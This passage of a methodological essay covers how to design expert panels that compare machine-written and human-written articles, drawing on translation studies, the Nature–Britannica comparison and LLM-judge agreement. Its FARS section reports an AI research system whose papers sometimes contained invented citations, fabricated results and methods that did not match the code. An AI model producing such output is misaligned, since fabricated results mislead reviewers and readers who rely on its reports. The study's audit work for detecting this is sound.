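Experts' judgements can also depend on how close the topic is to their speciality. In a follow-up exercise, Hwang and colleagues showed experts the passages whose relevance an LLM judge had assessed differently from them, along with the LLM's explanations. Near-experts switched to the LLM's answer significantly more often than deep experts, who tended to call the difference subjective. A reviewer working slightly outside their speciality may therefore accept a confident explanation that a closer specialist would question.

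Reviewers may also mark a text down because they suspect that a machine wrote it. The headache specialists often recognised their colleagues' answers, so dislike of machine writing may have influenced their choices. But suspicion cannot explain every preference for human writing. The readers of translated novels preferred the human translations even though they could not reliably tell which versions were human.

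Expert grading is also expensive and slow. Hwang and colleagues paid their experts about $31 an hour, and ranking three reports took 45 to 50 minutes. At that rate, having two experts rank three reports on each of 200 questions would cost about $9,800. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues collected almost 2,000 comparisons per model, each taking over an hour. If graders handled each comparison separately, grading each model took about a year of full-time work for one person.

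### What the agreement figures measure

Published agreement rates range from barely better than chance to very good, but they do not all measure the same thing. The OpenScholar figures below come from Hwang and colleagues' table of earlier work.

| Study and question | Two experts agree | LLM judge agrees with expert | One expert calls a tie, the other picks a winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| LitReview Arena, overall utility | 86.1% | 60.6% | Rule not given |
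| LitReview Arena, research suggestions | 55.6% | 62.0% | Rule not given |
| LitReview Arena, claim support | 55.6% | 55.4% | Rule not given |
| GDPval, better work | 70.8% | 65.7% | Half an agreement |
| OpenScholar, better answer | 68% | 50% | Rule not given |
| Hwang and colleagues, better report | 55.0% | 51.6% | Disagreement |
| Artiles and colleagues, better report | 58% | 68% | No ties reported |

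GDPval's figure is the easiest to correct for chance because Patwardhan and colleagues publish their formula. A verdict H is 1 if the grader preferred the machine's work, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders,

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

so a tie against a win counts as half an agreement. Under this rule, two graders who voted at random in the same proportions would agree at least 50% of the time, whatever those proportions were. Putting 50% into the kappa formula gives (0.708 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.42.

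That is an upper limit, because chance agreement rises when the votes lean one way or include ties. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons. If it lost the rest, random voting in those proportions would produce 78% agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues found that graders agreed most about the weakest models, and they suggest this is because weak work is easier to tell from a professional's. But some of that extra agreement would have appeared even if the graders had voted at random.

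In LitReview Arena, agreement between experts depended heavily on the question. Two experts agreed 86.1% of the time on overall utility, meaning which draft they would rather start from, but only 55.6% of the time on which draft supported its claims better. Zhao and colleagues do not say how many pairs two experts graded, but all five of their agreement figures match multiples of 1/36, which suggests a sample of about 36 pairs. If so, the margins of error are about 11 points for the first figure and 16 for the second, though the difference between them is probably still real.

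Agreement among graders also depends on which texts they grade. Hwang and colleagues compared six systems, several of them similar in quality. When they limited the analysis to one strong, one middling and one weak system, agreement rose substantially. Including an obviously bad system can therefore raise agreement even when the graders are the same.

### How the choice of grader changed rankings in translation

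Machine translation researchers had this argument several years earlier. In 2018 Hassan and colleagues announced that their system had reached "human parity" in translating news from Chinese to English. Bilingual crowd workers had scored isolated sentences and shown no significant preference for professional translations.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to compare the same translations. When the translators judged which version of a single sentence better conveyed the Chinese, they chose the machine's 103 times and the human's 86 times, a difference that could be due to chance. When they judged whole articles, they chose the human translation 104 times and the machine's 74 times, a statistically significant difference.

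In one article in the set, the human translator consistently called an app "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine gave it three different names in six sentences. Even a well-qualified reader cannot notice this when seeing one sentence at a time. The system translated each sentence separately, so the result may not hold for newer systems that read the whole document. But a fact checker that splits an article into separate claims also cannot notice inconsistencies between them.

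Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) tested the graders more directly in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. They took translations from a 2020 contest and had professional translators mark every error in context, with five penalty points for most major errors and one for most minor ones. They also had crowd workers and a separate group of professionals grade the same translations on a scale from 0 to 6. For Chinese to English, the results were:

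| Graders and method | Human translation A | Human translation B | Best machine translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest's crowd workers | Not graded | 9th of 9 | 1st |
| Crowd workers, 0–6 | 5.09 (2nd of 10) | 5.03 (7th) | 5.11 (1st) |
| Professionals, 0–6 | 4.34 (1st) | 4.29 (2nd) | 4.03 (3rd) |
| Professionals, penalty points | 3.43 (1st) | 3.62 (2nd) | 5.03 (3rd) |

The contest's crowd workers compared each translation with a human reference instead of the Chinese original, which may have contributed to the odd result. The two groups who used the 0–6 scale, crowd workers and professionals, saw the same material, so comparing them is fairer. These crowd workers gave all ten translations nearly the same high score, while the professionals were stricter and distinguished the human translations from the rest.

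Graders with some expertise were not always reliable. The researchers and translators who graded English-to-German translations for the contest ranked one human translation last of ten. Linguists had deliberately reworded it as much as possible. The professionals in the new study ranked it third, above every machine. Freitag and colleagues suspect that less qualified graders prefer literal translations because these are easier to check.

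The professionals' ranking applies to systems from 2020. By the 2025 contest, human translations were outside the top group in most language pairs.

### Noise, differing standards and shared bias

Collecting more judgements reduces only one kind of unreliability, random error. A reviewer may be tired, miss a sentence or decide a close call arbitrarily. If each reviewer independently picks the better text 70% of the time, the majority of five reviewers will pick it 84% of the time, and the majority of 15 will pick it 95% of the time.

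Experts who often disagree can still be useful as a panel, as the translators in the 2018 study were. When they judged how well whole articles conveyed the Chinese, two translators gave the same verdict only 49% of the time, for a kappa of 0.13. The panel's 200 combined verdicts nevertheless favoured the human translations. Läubli and colleagues checked for carelessness by mixing in translations with scrambled words, and they replaced one translator who did badly on these. The others were careful and missed only one of 40 scrambled articles.

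Averaging out noise can take many ratings. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking required about 950 sentence ratings per system for English to German translation and about 3,700 for Chinese to English.

Adding more reviewers doesn't settle other disagreements, because reviewers apply different standards. One of the 2018 translators never called a tie, while another called 15 in 50 articles. In the 2021 study, the harshest Chinese-to-English grader gave 79% more penalty points than the most lenient. This had little effect on the ranking because each grader marked all ten translations of the same documents. Differences in priorities are harder to correct for. One of Hwang and colleagues' experts tended to prefer the reports they had rated highest for relevance and coverage, while another put far more weight on whether the citations supported the claims. These two could disagree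 about a well-cited report with gaps in its coverage without either being wrong.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) examined such priorities in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*. They hired experts in seven fields, each with at least a bachelor's degree in the subject, to choose between two answers and explain why. In one set of pairs, one answer was by GPT-3 and the other by a Reddit user. The experts preferred GPT-3's answer 61.8% of the time. The figure was 90% in economics and law but only 24% in history, where the human answers were longest. GPT-3 was being held to a low standard in these comparisons, because the human writers were volunteers on a public forum.

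The experts' agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Xu and colleagues do not treat the disagreements as failures, because the experts' explanations showed that they weighed the same qualities differently. Experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times in 50 explanations, compared with 20 times in 50 for crowd workers. Completeness decided the verdict twice as often for experts as for crowd workers, who cared more about brevity and specific detail. The two groups had judged different answers, which may explain some of the difference.

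A larger panel gives a steadier average of its members' standards, but that average still depends on who was invited. If 60% of reviewers put citations first and 40% put readability first, a better-cited text will beat a more readable one, and it will lose if those proportions are reversed. Showing reviewers the same pair again some weeks later can help distinguish differing standards from noise. Reviewers who disagree because their standards differ will mostly repeat their verdicts, while noisy reviewers will often change theirs.

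Shared bias is the most dangerous of the three because it makes reviewers agree. Suppose some feature of the worse text is so attractive that each reviewer picks the better text only 40% of the time. The majority of five reviewers will then be right 32% of the time, and the majority of 15 only 21%.

Answer length might bias expert judgement. In Xu and colleagues' data, always choosing the longer answer would have matched the experts 68% of the time, almost as often as the best metric did (69%). Experts matched one another 80% of the time. However, longer answers may also be more complete, and the experts said they valued completeness, so this does not prove a bias.

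In one case, the question was why people go bald on top but not at the sides. An expert preferred GPT-3's answer because it gave both hormonal and environmental causes, while the human answer offered only one theory. The same expert then wrote that 95% of cases are genetic. The expert had credited GPT-3's answer for giving a second cause, even though neither answer mentioned the one the expert considered most important.

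### Why a judge can match experts and still misjudge human text

An agreement rate is an average over the pairs in the sample, so it can hide poor agreement on a small share of them. Suppose nine machines and one human writer are compared in every possible pair, equally often. Only nine of the 45 pairs, or 20%, include the human. A judge that agrees with experts on 80% of the machine pairs and 20% of the human ones will agree with them on 68% of all pairs. GPT-5.5 also scored 68% in the study by Artiles and colleagues, but no pair in that study included human text, so the score doesn't measure how often it agrees with experts on pairs that do.

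A judge model can agree with experts as often as they agree with one another and still rank drafts very differently. In LitReview Arena, Qwen3-235B agreed with the experts about as often as they agreed with each other on claim support, and more often on research suggestions. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the judge got half credit when experts picked neither draft, but it passes on both questions by the standard Artiles and colleagues applied. Yet it ranked the human drafts eighth of ten on both, while the experts ranked them first. Experts' random errors mostly cancel out over many comparisons, but a judge that repeatedly marks down human drafts will rank them too low however many comparisons it makes.

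Freitag and colleagues found the same problem in the automatic metrics entered in the 2020 translation contest. They calculated how well each metric's ranking matched the graders' ranking, first for machine translations alone and then with human translations included. The table gives the average rank correlation.

| Languages and graders | Machine translations only | With human translations added |
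|---|---|---|
| English to German, professionals | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| English to German, contest's graders | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chinese to English, professionals | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Chinese to English, contest's graders | 0.31 | 0.43 |

The averages cover only seven or eight machine systems per language pair, so the exact values are uncertain. But adding one or two human translations removed most of the metrics' agreement with the professionals' rankings. It made little difference to their agreement with the contest's own graders for German, and improved it for Chinese. Those graders had also ranked some human translations near the bottom, so they and the metrics were making similar mistakes. A developer who validated a metric against those graders would have seen no sign that it misjudged human text, even with human translations in the sample.

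## Designing a panel: articles, reviewers and blinding

Experts were comparing anonymous factual articles long before language models could write them. In December 2005 the journal *Nature* published a comparison of Wikipedia and the *Encyclopædia Britannica*. Its reporters chose 50 scientific subjects and sent both encyclopedias' entries on each to an expert, without saying which was which. In the 42 usable reviews, the experts listed 162 factual errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia (about four per entry) and 123 in Britannica (about three). Four of the errors in each encyclopedia were serious.

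*Nature* reported that Wikipedia came close to Britannica in accuracy. Encyclopædia Britannica, in *Fatally Flawed* (2006), replied that a third more errors was a large difference, and demanded a retraction. It objected to how the journal had prepared the articles and handled the reviews:

- One reviewer received only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids, then reported omissions that the rest of the article covered.
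- For the aldol reaction, a topic in chemistry, the reporters joined passages from two articles and added a transition of their own.
- Some entries came from Britannica's yearbook or its encyclopedia for students.
- Nobody checked the reviewers' claims. One reviewer objected to the spelling of the Italian town of Crotone, although Britannica had used the standard form.
- Some "omissions" were editorial choices. The article on the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia, explained the reaction in words and left out the equation because it was meant for general readers.

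*Nature* (2006) refused to retract its comparison. It had chosen the subjects in advance, used whatever Britannica's website returned for them, and in a few cases taken excerpts from both encyclopedias to keep the lengths comparable. In a later point-by-point reply, *Nature* conceded that the combined aldol entry may have confused its reviewer. It also noted that Britannica disputed fewer than half of the 123 errors.

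The journal's main defence was that reviewers did not know the source of each entry, so their honest mistakes would have affected both encyclopedias equally. Even if so, such mistakes make the two look more alike. Suppose reviewers wrongly reported 40 errors in each encyclopedia. The real totals would be 122 for Wikipedia and 83 for Britannica, so Wikipedia would have had 47% more errors instead of 32% more.

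Blinding also does not help when the problem lies in one of the texts. If one encyclopedia has brief articles for lay readers and the reviewers expect a specialist's treatment, they will report more omissions in it even without knowing its name. The reporters tried to prevent this by discarding omissions that a typical encyclopedia user would not miss, so they decided case by case which of the experts' objections counted. Outsiders could not check those decisions because *Nature* kept the full reviews confidential. Its reviewers had not expected anyone to forward their reports, and some reports revealed who had written them. An organiser can avoid this by asking reviewers beforehand for permission to publish their reports without names.

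### Choosing the articles

The first decision is who will read the article and why. Leaving out an equation is a fault in an article for chemistry students but may be a good choice in one for general readers, so writers, systems and reviewers all need the same description of the reader. Without one, comparisons can mislead. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, for example, reports that an automated check found a hallucination rate of 40.6% in human experts' plain-language summaries of medical research and 9.6% in language models' scientific summaries. The experts had probably added explanations for lay readers, and the check may have counted these as unsupported content. The two sets of summaries also came from different datasets, so the rates do not establish whether the experts or the models were more faithful to their sources.

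The organiser should choose topics before seeing any output, because anyone who has seen it can favour topics on which the system does well or badly. OpenAI did the latter when it chose difficult tasks for HealthBench Professional. Taking topics from existing human articles is also a problem, because the question then fits the article, as may have happened in LitReview Arena. Drawing topics at random from an editor's commissioning list or from readers' requests avoids both problems. The organiser also needs a rule for replacing topics when a system fails to finish or a reviewer never replies, as happened with some of *Nature*'s 50 pairs.

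The human text can be a published article or one written for the test. A published article has had the usual time and editing, but a reviewer may recognise it, and a recent one may contain AI-generated text. Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence without consensus?*, compared human and machine abstracts of urology papers from 2025 and 2026, and acknowledged that they could not rule out AI editing in the human ones. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, reduced that risk by using machine-learning papers from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But a model is more likely to have seen older articles in training, and they may look dated beside a new machine article.

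Commissioning new articles solves these problems if the writers are qualified and have far more time than the hour or so that OpenScholar's writers spent on each answer. Forty articles at 16 hours each would cost about $20,000 at the $31 an hour that Hwang and colleagues paid their experts. The organiser should report the hours, the pay and any software the writers used.

The instructions to writers can also affect the result. Lozano and colleagues banned ChatGPT but allowed Grammarly for checking grammar. They asked their headache specialists to write as if for a reputable journal and to avoid opinions that might be too controversial. Reviewers later praised answers for their expert judgement, so the request to avoid such opinions may have reduced the specialists' advantage.

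Human and machine writers need the same brief and length limit. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a study at a Dutch hospital, physicians' summaries averaged 204 words and the language model's 124. The physicians' median score was half a point higher for completeness and the model's was half a point higher for conciseness, and both had a median total of 14 out of 15. The equal totals may mean that the summaries were equally good, or only that the scoring gave as much credit for length as for brevity.

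A length limit works only if someone enforces it. Hack and colleagues asked three models for abstracts of 230 to 250 words, but 35 of the 45 abstracts were longer. The published human abstracts ranged from 135 to 572 words, and the three shortest and the longest in the set were all human, so an unusual length could have revealed the author. When a draft is too long, its writer, human or machine, should shorten it. If the organiser cuts it, the reviewers will be judging the organiser's choice of content, as happened with Britannica's article on lipids.

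A test of writing ability should also give the machines and the experts the same full texts, unlike the headache study, in which the machines read only abstracts. If the test is meant to help someone decide whether to buy a particular product, it should keep that product's limited access to sources, because the buyer needs to know how the product performs with it.

The system must not be able to read the human article it is competing with. Telling it not to read the article is unreliable, as the leakage in *Wiki Live Challenge* showed. Hack and colleagues switched off web search and removed titles, authors and journal names from the material they gave the models. A research system needs the web, so the organiser has to block the article and its copies on other sites, log every page the system opens, and search its output for long passages shared with the human text. If the human article is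 new, it is simpler and safer to keep it unpublished until the test is over.

The organiser can test the panel by including a few deliberately weak human texts, as Läubli and colleagues did with scrambled translations. For articles, the organiser could commission a rushed and a careful version on the same topic. A panel that cannot tell those apart is unlikely to judge reliably between a machine's article and an expert's.

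Planting errors in some copies also shows how many mistakes reviewers miss. If they find six of ten planted errors and report 12 others in a machine's article, the article probably has about 20 errors of its own, provided that the reported ones are genuine and the machine's errors are about as easy to notice as the planted ones. *Nature* did not plant errors, so its totals may be too low as well as too high.

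### Choosing the reviewers

Domain experts are best placed to judge accuracy and emphasis, and professional editors to judge structure, tone and readiness to publish. *Nature* asked its scientists to look only for errors and ignored their comments on style. Several still said that the Wikipedia entry they had read was poorly structured and confusing, which is a serious fault in an encyclopedia but could not be included in the error count. Britannica complained that the reviewers were scientists, not encyclopedists, and were overruling its editors on what a general reader needed. If each group is asked separate questions, neither has to judge outside its competence. Editors should see the experts' list of errors before deciding whether an article is fit to publish, since false claims can be easy to miss in fluent prose.

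Reviewers should know the article's specific topic, because the number of errors they find depends partly on how much they know about it. Michael Gordin, a historian who had written a book on the chemist Dmitry Mendeleev, found 19 errors in Wikipedia's entry on him and eight in Britannica's. Those two entries account for 27 of the study's 285 errors, and for 11 of the 39 extra errors found in Wikipedia. The entries may have been unusually poor, or Gordin may have noticed mistakes that a general historian of science would have missed. When the same person reads both articles, differences in reviewers' knowledge don't favour either one.

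Experts also make mistakes, so someone should check the errors they report. *Nature* did not ask its reviewers for sources because that would have taken too long. At 15 minutes each, checking all 285 errors would have taken about 71 hours, which is a lot for a news story but manageable for a study meant to guide an organisation's publishing. Checking can also confirm a disputed error. When Britannica insisted that the writer Bjørn Lomborg had been a committed Greenpeace activist, *Nature* could cite an interview in which Lomborg had denied it.

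Reviewers should not grade their own text. They also should not compare it with a machine's, as the writers at *Science* did. The headache specialists graded only one another's answers, but in a small field they may know one another's style and opinions. Recruiting reviewers separately from writers reduces that risk.

Written guidance alone does not make reviewers apply the same standard. Mel and Noir (2025), in *Public Service Algorithm*, recruited editors from European public broadcasters to rate 30 news articles on four criteria, and gave them a briefing and a guide that defined each criterion. One editor's average ratings ranged from 0.18 to 1.89 out of 5 across the criteria, while another's were above 3 on most of them. Reviewers can discover such differences beforehand by grading the same few practice articles and discussing their scores. The practice articles should not reveal which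 were machine-written, or reviewers will learn what to look for.

Practice can also show which criteria need rewriting. Mel and Noir measured the reliability of the editors' average ratings, where 1 would mean that the averages reflected only real differences between articles. Reliability was 0.94 for depth of analysis but 0.75 for whether a story was "forward-looking". Averaging over many people raises these figures. If 15 editors contributed to each average, the reliability of a single editor's rating would be about 0.52 for depth and only 0.16 for "forward-looking". A small panel would therefore learn little from the "forward-looking" criterion as worded.

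Some reviewers will not finish. Mel and Noir recruited 30 editors, of whom 27 took part, and the overall completion rate was 68.9%. One editor rated three articles and another gave a single rating. Missing ratings can distort a comparison when some reviewers are stricter than others. Suppose a strict editor would give each of two equally good articles a 1, and a lenient editor would give each a 3. If the strict editor rates both but the lenient editor rates only the first, the first article averages 2 and the second averages 1.

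If both articles in a pair go to the same reviewer, a reviewer who drops out leaves no half-finished comparison. At a completion rate of 69%, an organiser needs to assign about eight reviewers to get five judgements per pair. Mel and Noir had to exclude editors with too many missing ratings when they calculated agreement, so their reliability figures apply only to the more diligent editors.

Reviewers must also agree not to use a chatbot for their reviews, as Akpinar and colleagues asked of their participants. Otherwise the panel may partly become another LLM judge.

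### Hiding who wrote each text

Removing the author's name may not hide whether a person or a machine wrote an article. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, collected 150 articles of under 1,000 words from American newspapers, magazines and a news agency. A language model then wrote a counterpart to each, with the same title, subtitle and approximate length. Five people who often used language models for writing labelled all 300 articles as human or machine, and their majority vote was wrong only once. Four people who rarely or never did so did little better than chance on the first 60 articles, although they were confident in their answers.

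The five frequent users noticed words the models use often, such as "crucial", as well as formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. They also noticed that journalists keep writing "says", while the models switch to "notes" and "explains". The five users' work with language models included editing and copywriting, so the professional editors on a panel may well have the same skill. However, Russell and colleagues did not pick frequent users at random. After one early participant did very well, they recruited four others with similar backgrounds. The five were also looking for machine text, and a reviewer judging quality might not be. The models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, are no longer current.

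Shorter and more technical texts can be much harder to recognise. In the study by Hack and colleagues, eight urologists read 15 published abstracts and 45 that Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had written from the same papers in April 2026. Excluding the few cases in which they were unsure, they correctly identified 62.4% of the human abstracts and 49.3% of the machine ones, including only 40.0% of Claude's. Confident reviewers were no more accurate than hesitant ones. Seven of the eight were still in training, and an article of several thousand words would give readers many more clues.

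The headache specialists fell between these two groups, picking out the human answer 64% of the time. They knew that exactly one answer in each set of four was human, so they could work by elimination. An organiser can prevent this by including two human texts in some sets and none in others, and telling reviewers that the number varies.

Reviewers should receive both articles in the same font, markup and citation style, without authors' names, page headers or leftover web-scraping text. A script can make these changes without altering any sentences. Hack and colleagues changed only the section headings of the human abstracts, so that all 60 abstracts used the same four headings. Headings and bullet points within an article are harder to standardise because they are part of how the writer organised the material. The brief should therefore specify a house style for both the human and the machine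 to follow.

Rewriting the prose to disguise its origin would damage the test, because reviewers would then be grading the rewriter's sentences. Even small choices of wording may reflect a writer's understanding. One headache specialist took a summary's use of "midbrain", where its source used "mesencephalon", as a sign of a human author. Rewriting may also fail to hide the author. Russell and colleagues had 30 of the machine articles paraphrased, and the frequent users' majority vote still identified every one. Faults such as a typing error, or a short answer's claim to be a systematic review, should also stay in unless the publisher would normally correct them before an editor saw the text.

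### How beliefs about authorship change ratings

If blinding fails, reviewers may respond to the supposed author as well as to the text. Akpinar and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which people rated texts labelled "Human" much more highly than identical texts labelled "AI". They also cite a study by Parshakov and colleagues in which people preferred AI-written answers when the source was hidden, but the preference weakened once they knew it. Rae found that an AI label did not change readers' trust in a text's quality, but that they thought less of a creator who had used AI.

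Akpinar and colleagues tested disclosure with 69 readers trained in computing or statistics. Each reader saw human abstracts, abstracts by the small model Llama 3.1 8B, and human abstracts that the same model had edited. About half the readers knew which was which, and the rest had to guess. On a scale from −2 to 2, average trust was as follows:

| Abstract | Readers who had to guess | Readers who knew |
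|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Machine | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Human, edited by machine | 0.28 | 0.83 |

The human abstracts came slightly behind the machine's when readers had to guess the authorship, but ahead when readers knew it. With so few readers, part of that difference could be chance. When choosing a favourite among the three versions of each abstract, 55% of the readers who knew the authorship chose the edited version, while those who had to guess showed no significant preference.

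A prejudice against suspected machine text does the most harm when reviewers guess well. If they guess at random, they will suspect human and machine texts equally often, and the penalty will fall on both. A simple formula gives the resulting error in the comparison:

unfair gap = penalty for suspicion × (share of machine texts suspected − share of human texts suspected)

The table applies it to three groups of readers, assuming that suspicion lowers a text's score by half a point whoever wrote it:

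| Readers | Machine texts suspected | Human texts suspected | Unfair gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues' frequent users, GPT-4o articles | 93% | 3% | 0.45 points |
| Lozano and colleagues' headache specialists | 88% | 36% | 0.26 points |
| Hack and colleagues' urologists | 49% | 38% | 0.06 points |

The formula also gives the size of prejudice needed to explain a result. The headache specialists suspected Sonnet's answers of being machine-written 82% of the time, so suspicion would have to lower a usefulness score by about 1.7 points out of 10 to explain the human answers' whole lead over Sonnet's.

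To allow this calculation, the organiser should record whether each reviewer thinks a person or a machine wrote each text, how sure they are and whether they recognise the text. Reviewers should answer these questions only after submitting their verdicts, because trying to identify the author can change how they read. In the study by Akpinar and colleagues, readers who had to guess paid more attention to tone and turns of phrase, while those who knew who had written the abstract asked whether it gave enough evidence. If possible, reviewers should grade every text before being asked about any of them, since the first question will make them suspicious of the rest.

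Researchers can then break down the results by the reviewers' guesses. If reviewers prefer the human article about as often when they guess wrongly as when they guess correctly, prejudice is unlikely to explain their preference. A large difference is harder to interpret, because reviewers may suspect a machine when a text is poor. In *The role of large language models in the writing of surgical reviews*, three surgeons graded texts from 1 (very good) to 5 (very poor). Texts that at least one of them took for human averaged 1.96, and those they took for machine-written averaged 2.80. But only 48% of the references in the second group appeared in PubMed, compared with 67% in the first, so at least some of the difference in scores was deserved.

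Randomly assigned authorship labels can separate the two explanations. In a small side experiment, some reviewers would see an article labelled as a specialist's work, and others would see the same article labelled as a machine's. The text is identical, so any consistent difference in scores comes from the label. Because this misleads some reviewers, they should all agree beforehand that the study may withhold or misstate authorship, and learn the truth afterwards. The measured difference estimates the penalty in the formula, but is probably on the high side, since reviewers would doubt a printed label less than their own suspicions.

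## Designing a panel: scoring, sample size and the role of automatic metrics

Once reviewers have two comparable, unlabelled articles in front of them, the organiser has to decide what to ask. A choice between the two shows which is better but not whether either is fit to publish, and a list of errors leaves out everything an article does well. A score sheet with four parts covers both:

| Question | Answers | Who answers |
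|---|---|---|
| Which article would serve the intended reader better? | A, B, tie or both bad | Experts and editors |
| Which is better on a few named qualities? | The same four | Experts on accuracy and coverage, editors on structure and tone |
| Where are the errors? | Passage, type and severity | Experts |
| Could you publish this article? | As it is, after light editing, after heavy editing, no | Editors, for each article separately |

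### The score sheet

Without a "both bad" option, a reviewer who finds both articles unusable has to pick a winner or call a tie. Suppose two panels each compare 100 pairs and prefer the human article 30 times, the machine's 30 times and neither 40 times. If the tied articles were all excellent in the first panel and all worthless in the second, the win rates would be identical, but only the first panel's publisher could rely on the machine. Zhao and colleagues therefore keep "tie" and "both bad" as separate outcomes in their published data. A reviewer who answers "both bad" doesn't say which article is less bad, so the form should still ask for a preference.

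Reviewers should make their overall choice before answering questions about particular qualities. Otherwise they may add up their answers and neglect strengths that the form doesn't mention. The list of qualities should also be short. With five independent questions, each tested at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false finding is 23%, so the organiser should name one main question in advance.

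Graders' written reasons show what the scoring form has missed. Lozano and colleagues had two headache experts sort reviewers' comments by topic and found that reviewers valued synthesis and practical detail. Patwardhan and colleagues grouped graders' explanations in a similar way and found that GPT-5 lost mainly because of its formatting, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not followed instructions. Developers could not have learned which of these problems to fix from a win rate alone.

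Editors answering the publication question should also estimate the editing time, since "light editing" could mean ten minutes or three hours. They may underestimate how long it takes to check an article, which was the *Science* press team's main worry. Timing someone as they edit a few of the articles to a publishable standard would show how accurate the estimates are.

### Marking errors and settling disputes

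The 2021 translation study by Freitag and colleagues used a scheme called MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), with five penalty points for most major errors and one for most minor ones. The reviewer highlights a faulty passage, names the type of error and rates its severity. For articles, the types could include false statements, claims that the source doesn't support, contradictions and misleading emphasis. Omissions have no passage to highlight, so reviewers need to list them separately and explain why the intended reader would want the missing information.

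Weighting errors by severity can change which article scores higher. Suppose one article contains a wrong drug dose and two clumsy sentences, while another contains six clumsy sentences. The headache specialists took off one point per flaw, so they would deduct three points from the first article and six from the second. MQM would deduct seven from the first and six from the second, so the article with the wrong dose does worse. An organiser who thinks that no amount of clumsy prose is as bad as a wrong dose needs a larger penalty for the dose error, or a rule that one such error makes an article unpublishable.

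A panel should report penalties both per article and per 1,000 words. A total per article puts long articles at a disadvantage, but dividing by length lets a writer halve the penalty by doubling the article's length with padding that contains no errors.

Reviewers agree more when they judge small pieces of text. *LongEval* (2023), a set of guidelines for judging whether long summaries are faithful to their sources, reports a case in which the standard deviation between annotators' scores fell from 18.5 to 6.8 when they judged individual clauses. Scores based on only half of the clauses correlated at 0.89 with the full results.

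Checking half the text is therefore a reasonable way to compare systems, but not to clear an individual article for publication. If an article makes 300 claims and three are false, a reviewer who checks a random half of them has a 12% chance of finding all three.

Separate checkers should test each reported error against the sources, without knowing who wrote the article. They should also test a random sample of claims that nobody marked, to estimate how many errors the experts missed.

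When two graders disagree, a third can decide. Chen and colleagues used a third annotator whenever the first two disagreed widely, and sometimes revised their guidelines after reviewing such cases. It is best to revise guidelines during the practice round, because changing them midway through the study would hold early and late articles to different standards. The organiser should also keep the original verdicts, since agreement calculated after adjudication makes the graders look more consistent than they were.

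Some disputes will have no clear answer. If the checkers confirm 40 errors in the machine's articles and leave 10 in dispute, the machine's total is between 40 and 50. If they confirm 45 in the human articles and leave 2 in dispute, the human total is between 45 and 47. It is then impossible to determine from the study which set had fewer errors.

Reviewers can record their overall choice twice, before and after seeing the checked list of errors. If many switch, they initially missed faults that they consider important.

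### FARS: expert review with an integrity audit

In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) combined expert review with source checking on a large scale. FARS is a system built by the company Analemma that chooses a research question in AI, runs experiments and writes a short paper. It produced 166 papers in 417 hours, at about $1,120 each. Volunteer reviewers, almost all experienced, wrote 282 reviews of 140 of the papers. They used the ICLR conference's 0 to 10 rating scale, on which the acceptance threshold is 6.

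Reviewers also received each paper's code, experiment logs and raw results, and had to check its claims against them. They looked for eight kinds of problem, including invented citations, fabricated results and methods that did not match the code. For an encyclopedia article, the equivalent material would be the cited sources, along with a log of the pages the system opened or, if a person wrote the article, the writer's notes.

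The reviewers recorded an integrity violation in 47 reviews, affecting 39 papers. Readers may not be able to spot a violation from the paper alone, because a table of invented results looks just like a real one. Violations appeared in 43.5% of reviews with a rating of 0 and 2.0% of those with a rating of 6. A good rating still doesn't guarantee honest results, because the same person rated the paper and checked it for violations, so finding one may have lowered the rating.

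A language model then searched the reviewers' written comments for the same eight problems and found at least one in 44.0% of reviews, whereas reviewers had recorded a formal violation in only 16.7%. They had recorded one in 16 of the 21 reviews that mentioned fabricated results, but in only four of the 31 that mentioned faults of language or reasoning. A form with a severity rating for each problem would have recorded these differences.

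At least 31 of the 39 papers had a violation that only one reviewer recorded. Some of these papers had no second reviewer. In the rest, the second reviewer either missed the problem or thought it less serious. Tang and colleagues conclude that the audit reliably catches the most serious failures, but they planted no errors, so nobody knows how many the reviewers missed.

The study also shows what to avoid when assigning reviewers. Reviewers chose which papers to review, and each paper received one to three reviews. Of the 16 papers with an average rating of 6, 14 had a single reviewer, and the other two were among the 95 papers with more than one. Every article should have the same number of reviewers, because one generous reviewer can lift a paper to the top more easily than two or three can. Two of the paper's authors were among the named reviewers, and 74.5% of the reviews involved help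 from a language model, mostly for polishing and summarising.

An automated reviewer gave FARS papers an average score of 5.00, compared with 3.23 from human reviewers. Neither graded human-written papers in this study, so the automated reviewer may be lenient towards all papers or only towards machine-written ones. Only the second kind of leniency would favour machine-written papers in a comparison with expert-written ones.

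### How many articles and judgements

Power is the chance that a study will detect a difference that really exists. Suppose reviewers prefer the human article 60% of the time, and the organiser wants an 80% chance of showing that this is not an even split. The number of independent judgements needed is

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194

where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power.

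Five judgements of the same pair are not independent, because an unusually good or bad article affects all five. If the correlation between judgements of the same pair is 0.3, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2

to about 427 judgements. That means 86 pairs and 430 judgements, or 430 hours at an hour each.

The best number of reviewers per pair depends on what the articles cost. The last column below applies when the organiser commissions a human article for every pair and each takes 16 hours to write.

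| Reviewers per pair | Pairs needed | Judgements, at one hour each | Total hours with writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | 194 | 3,298 |
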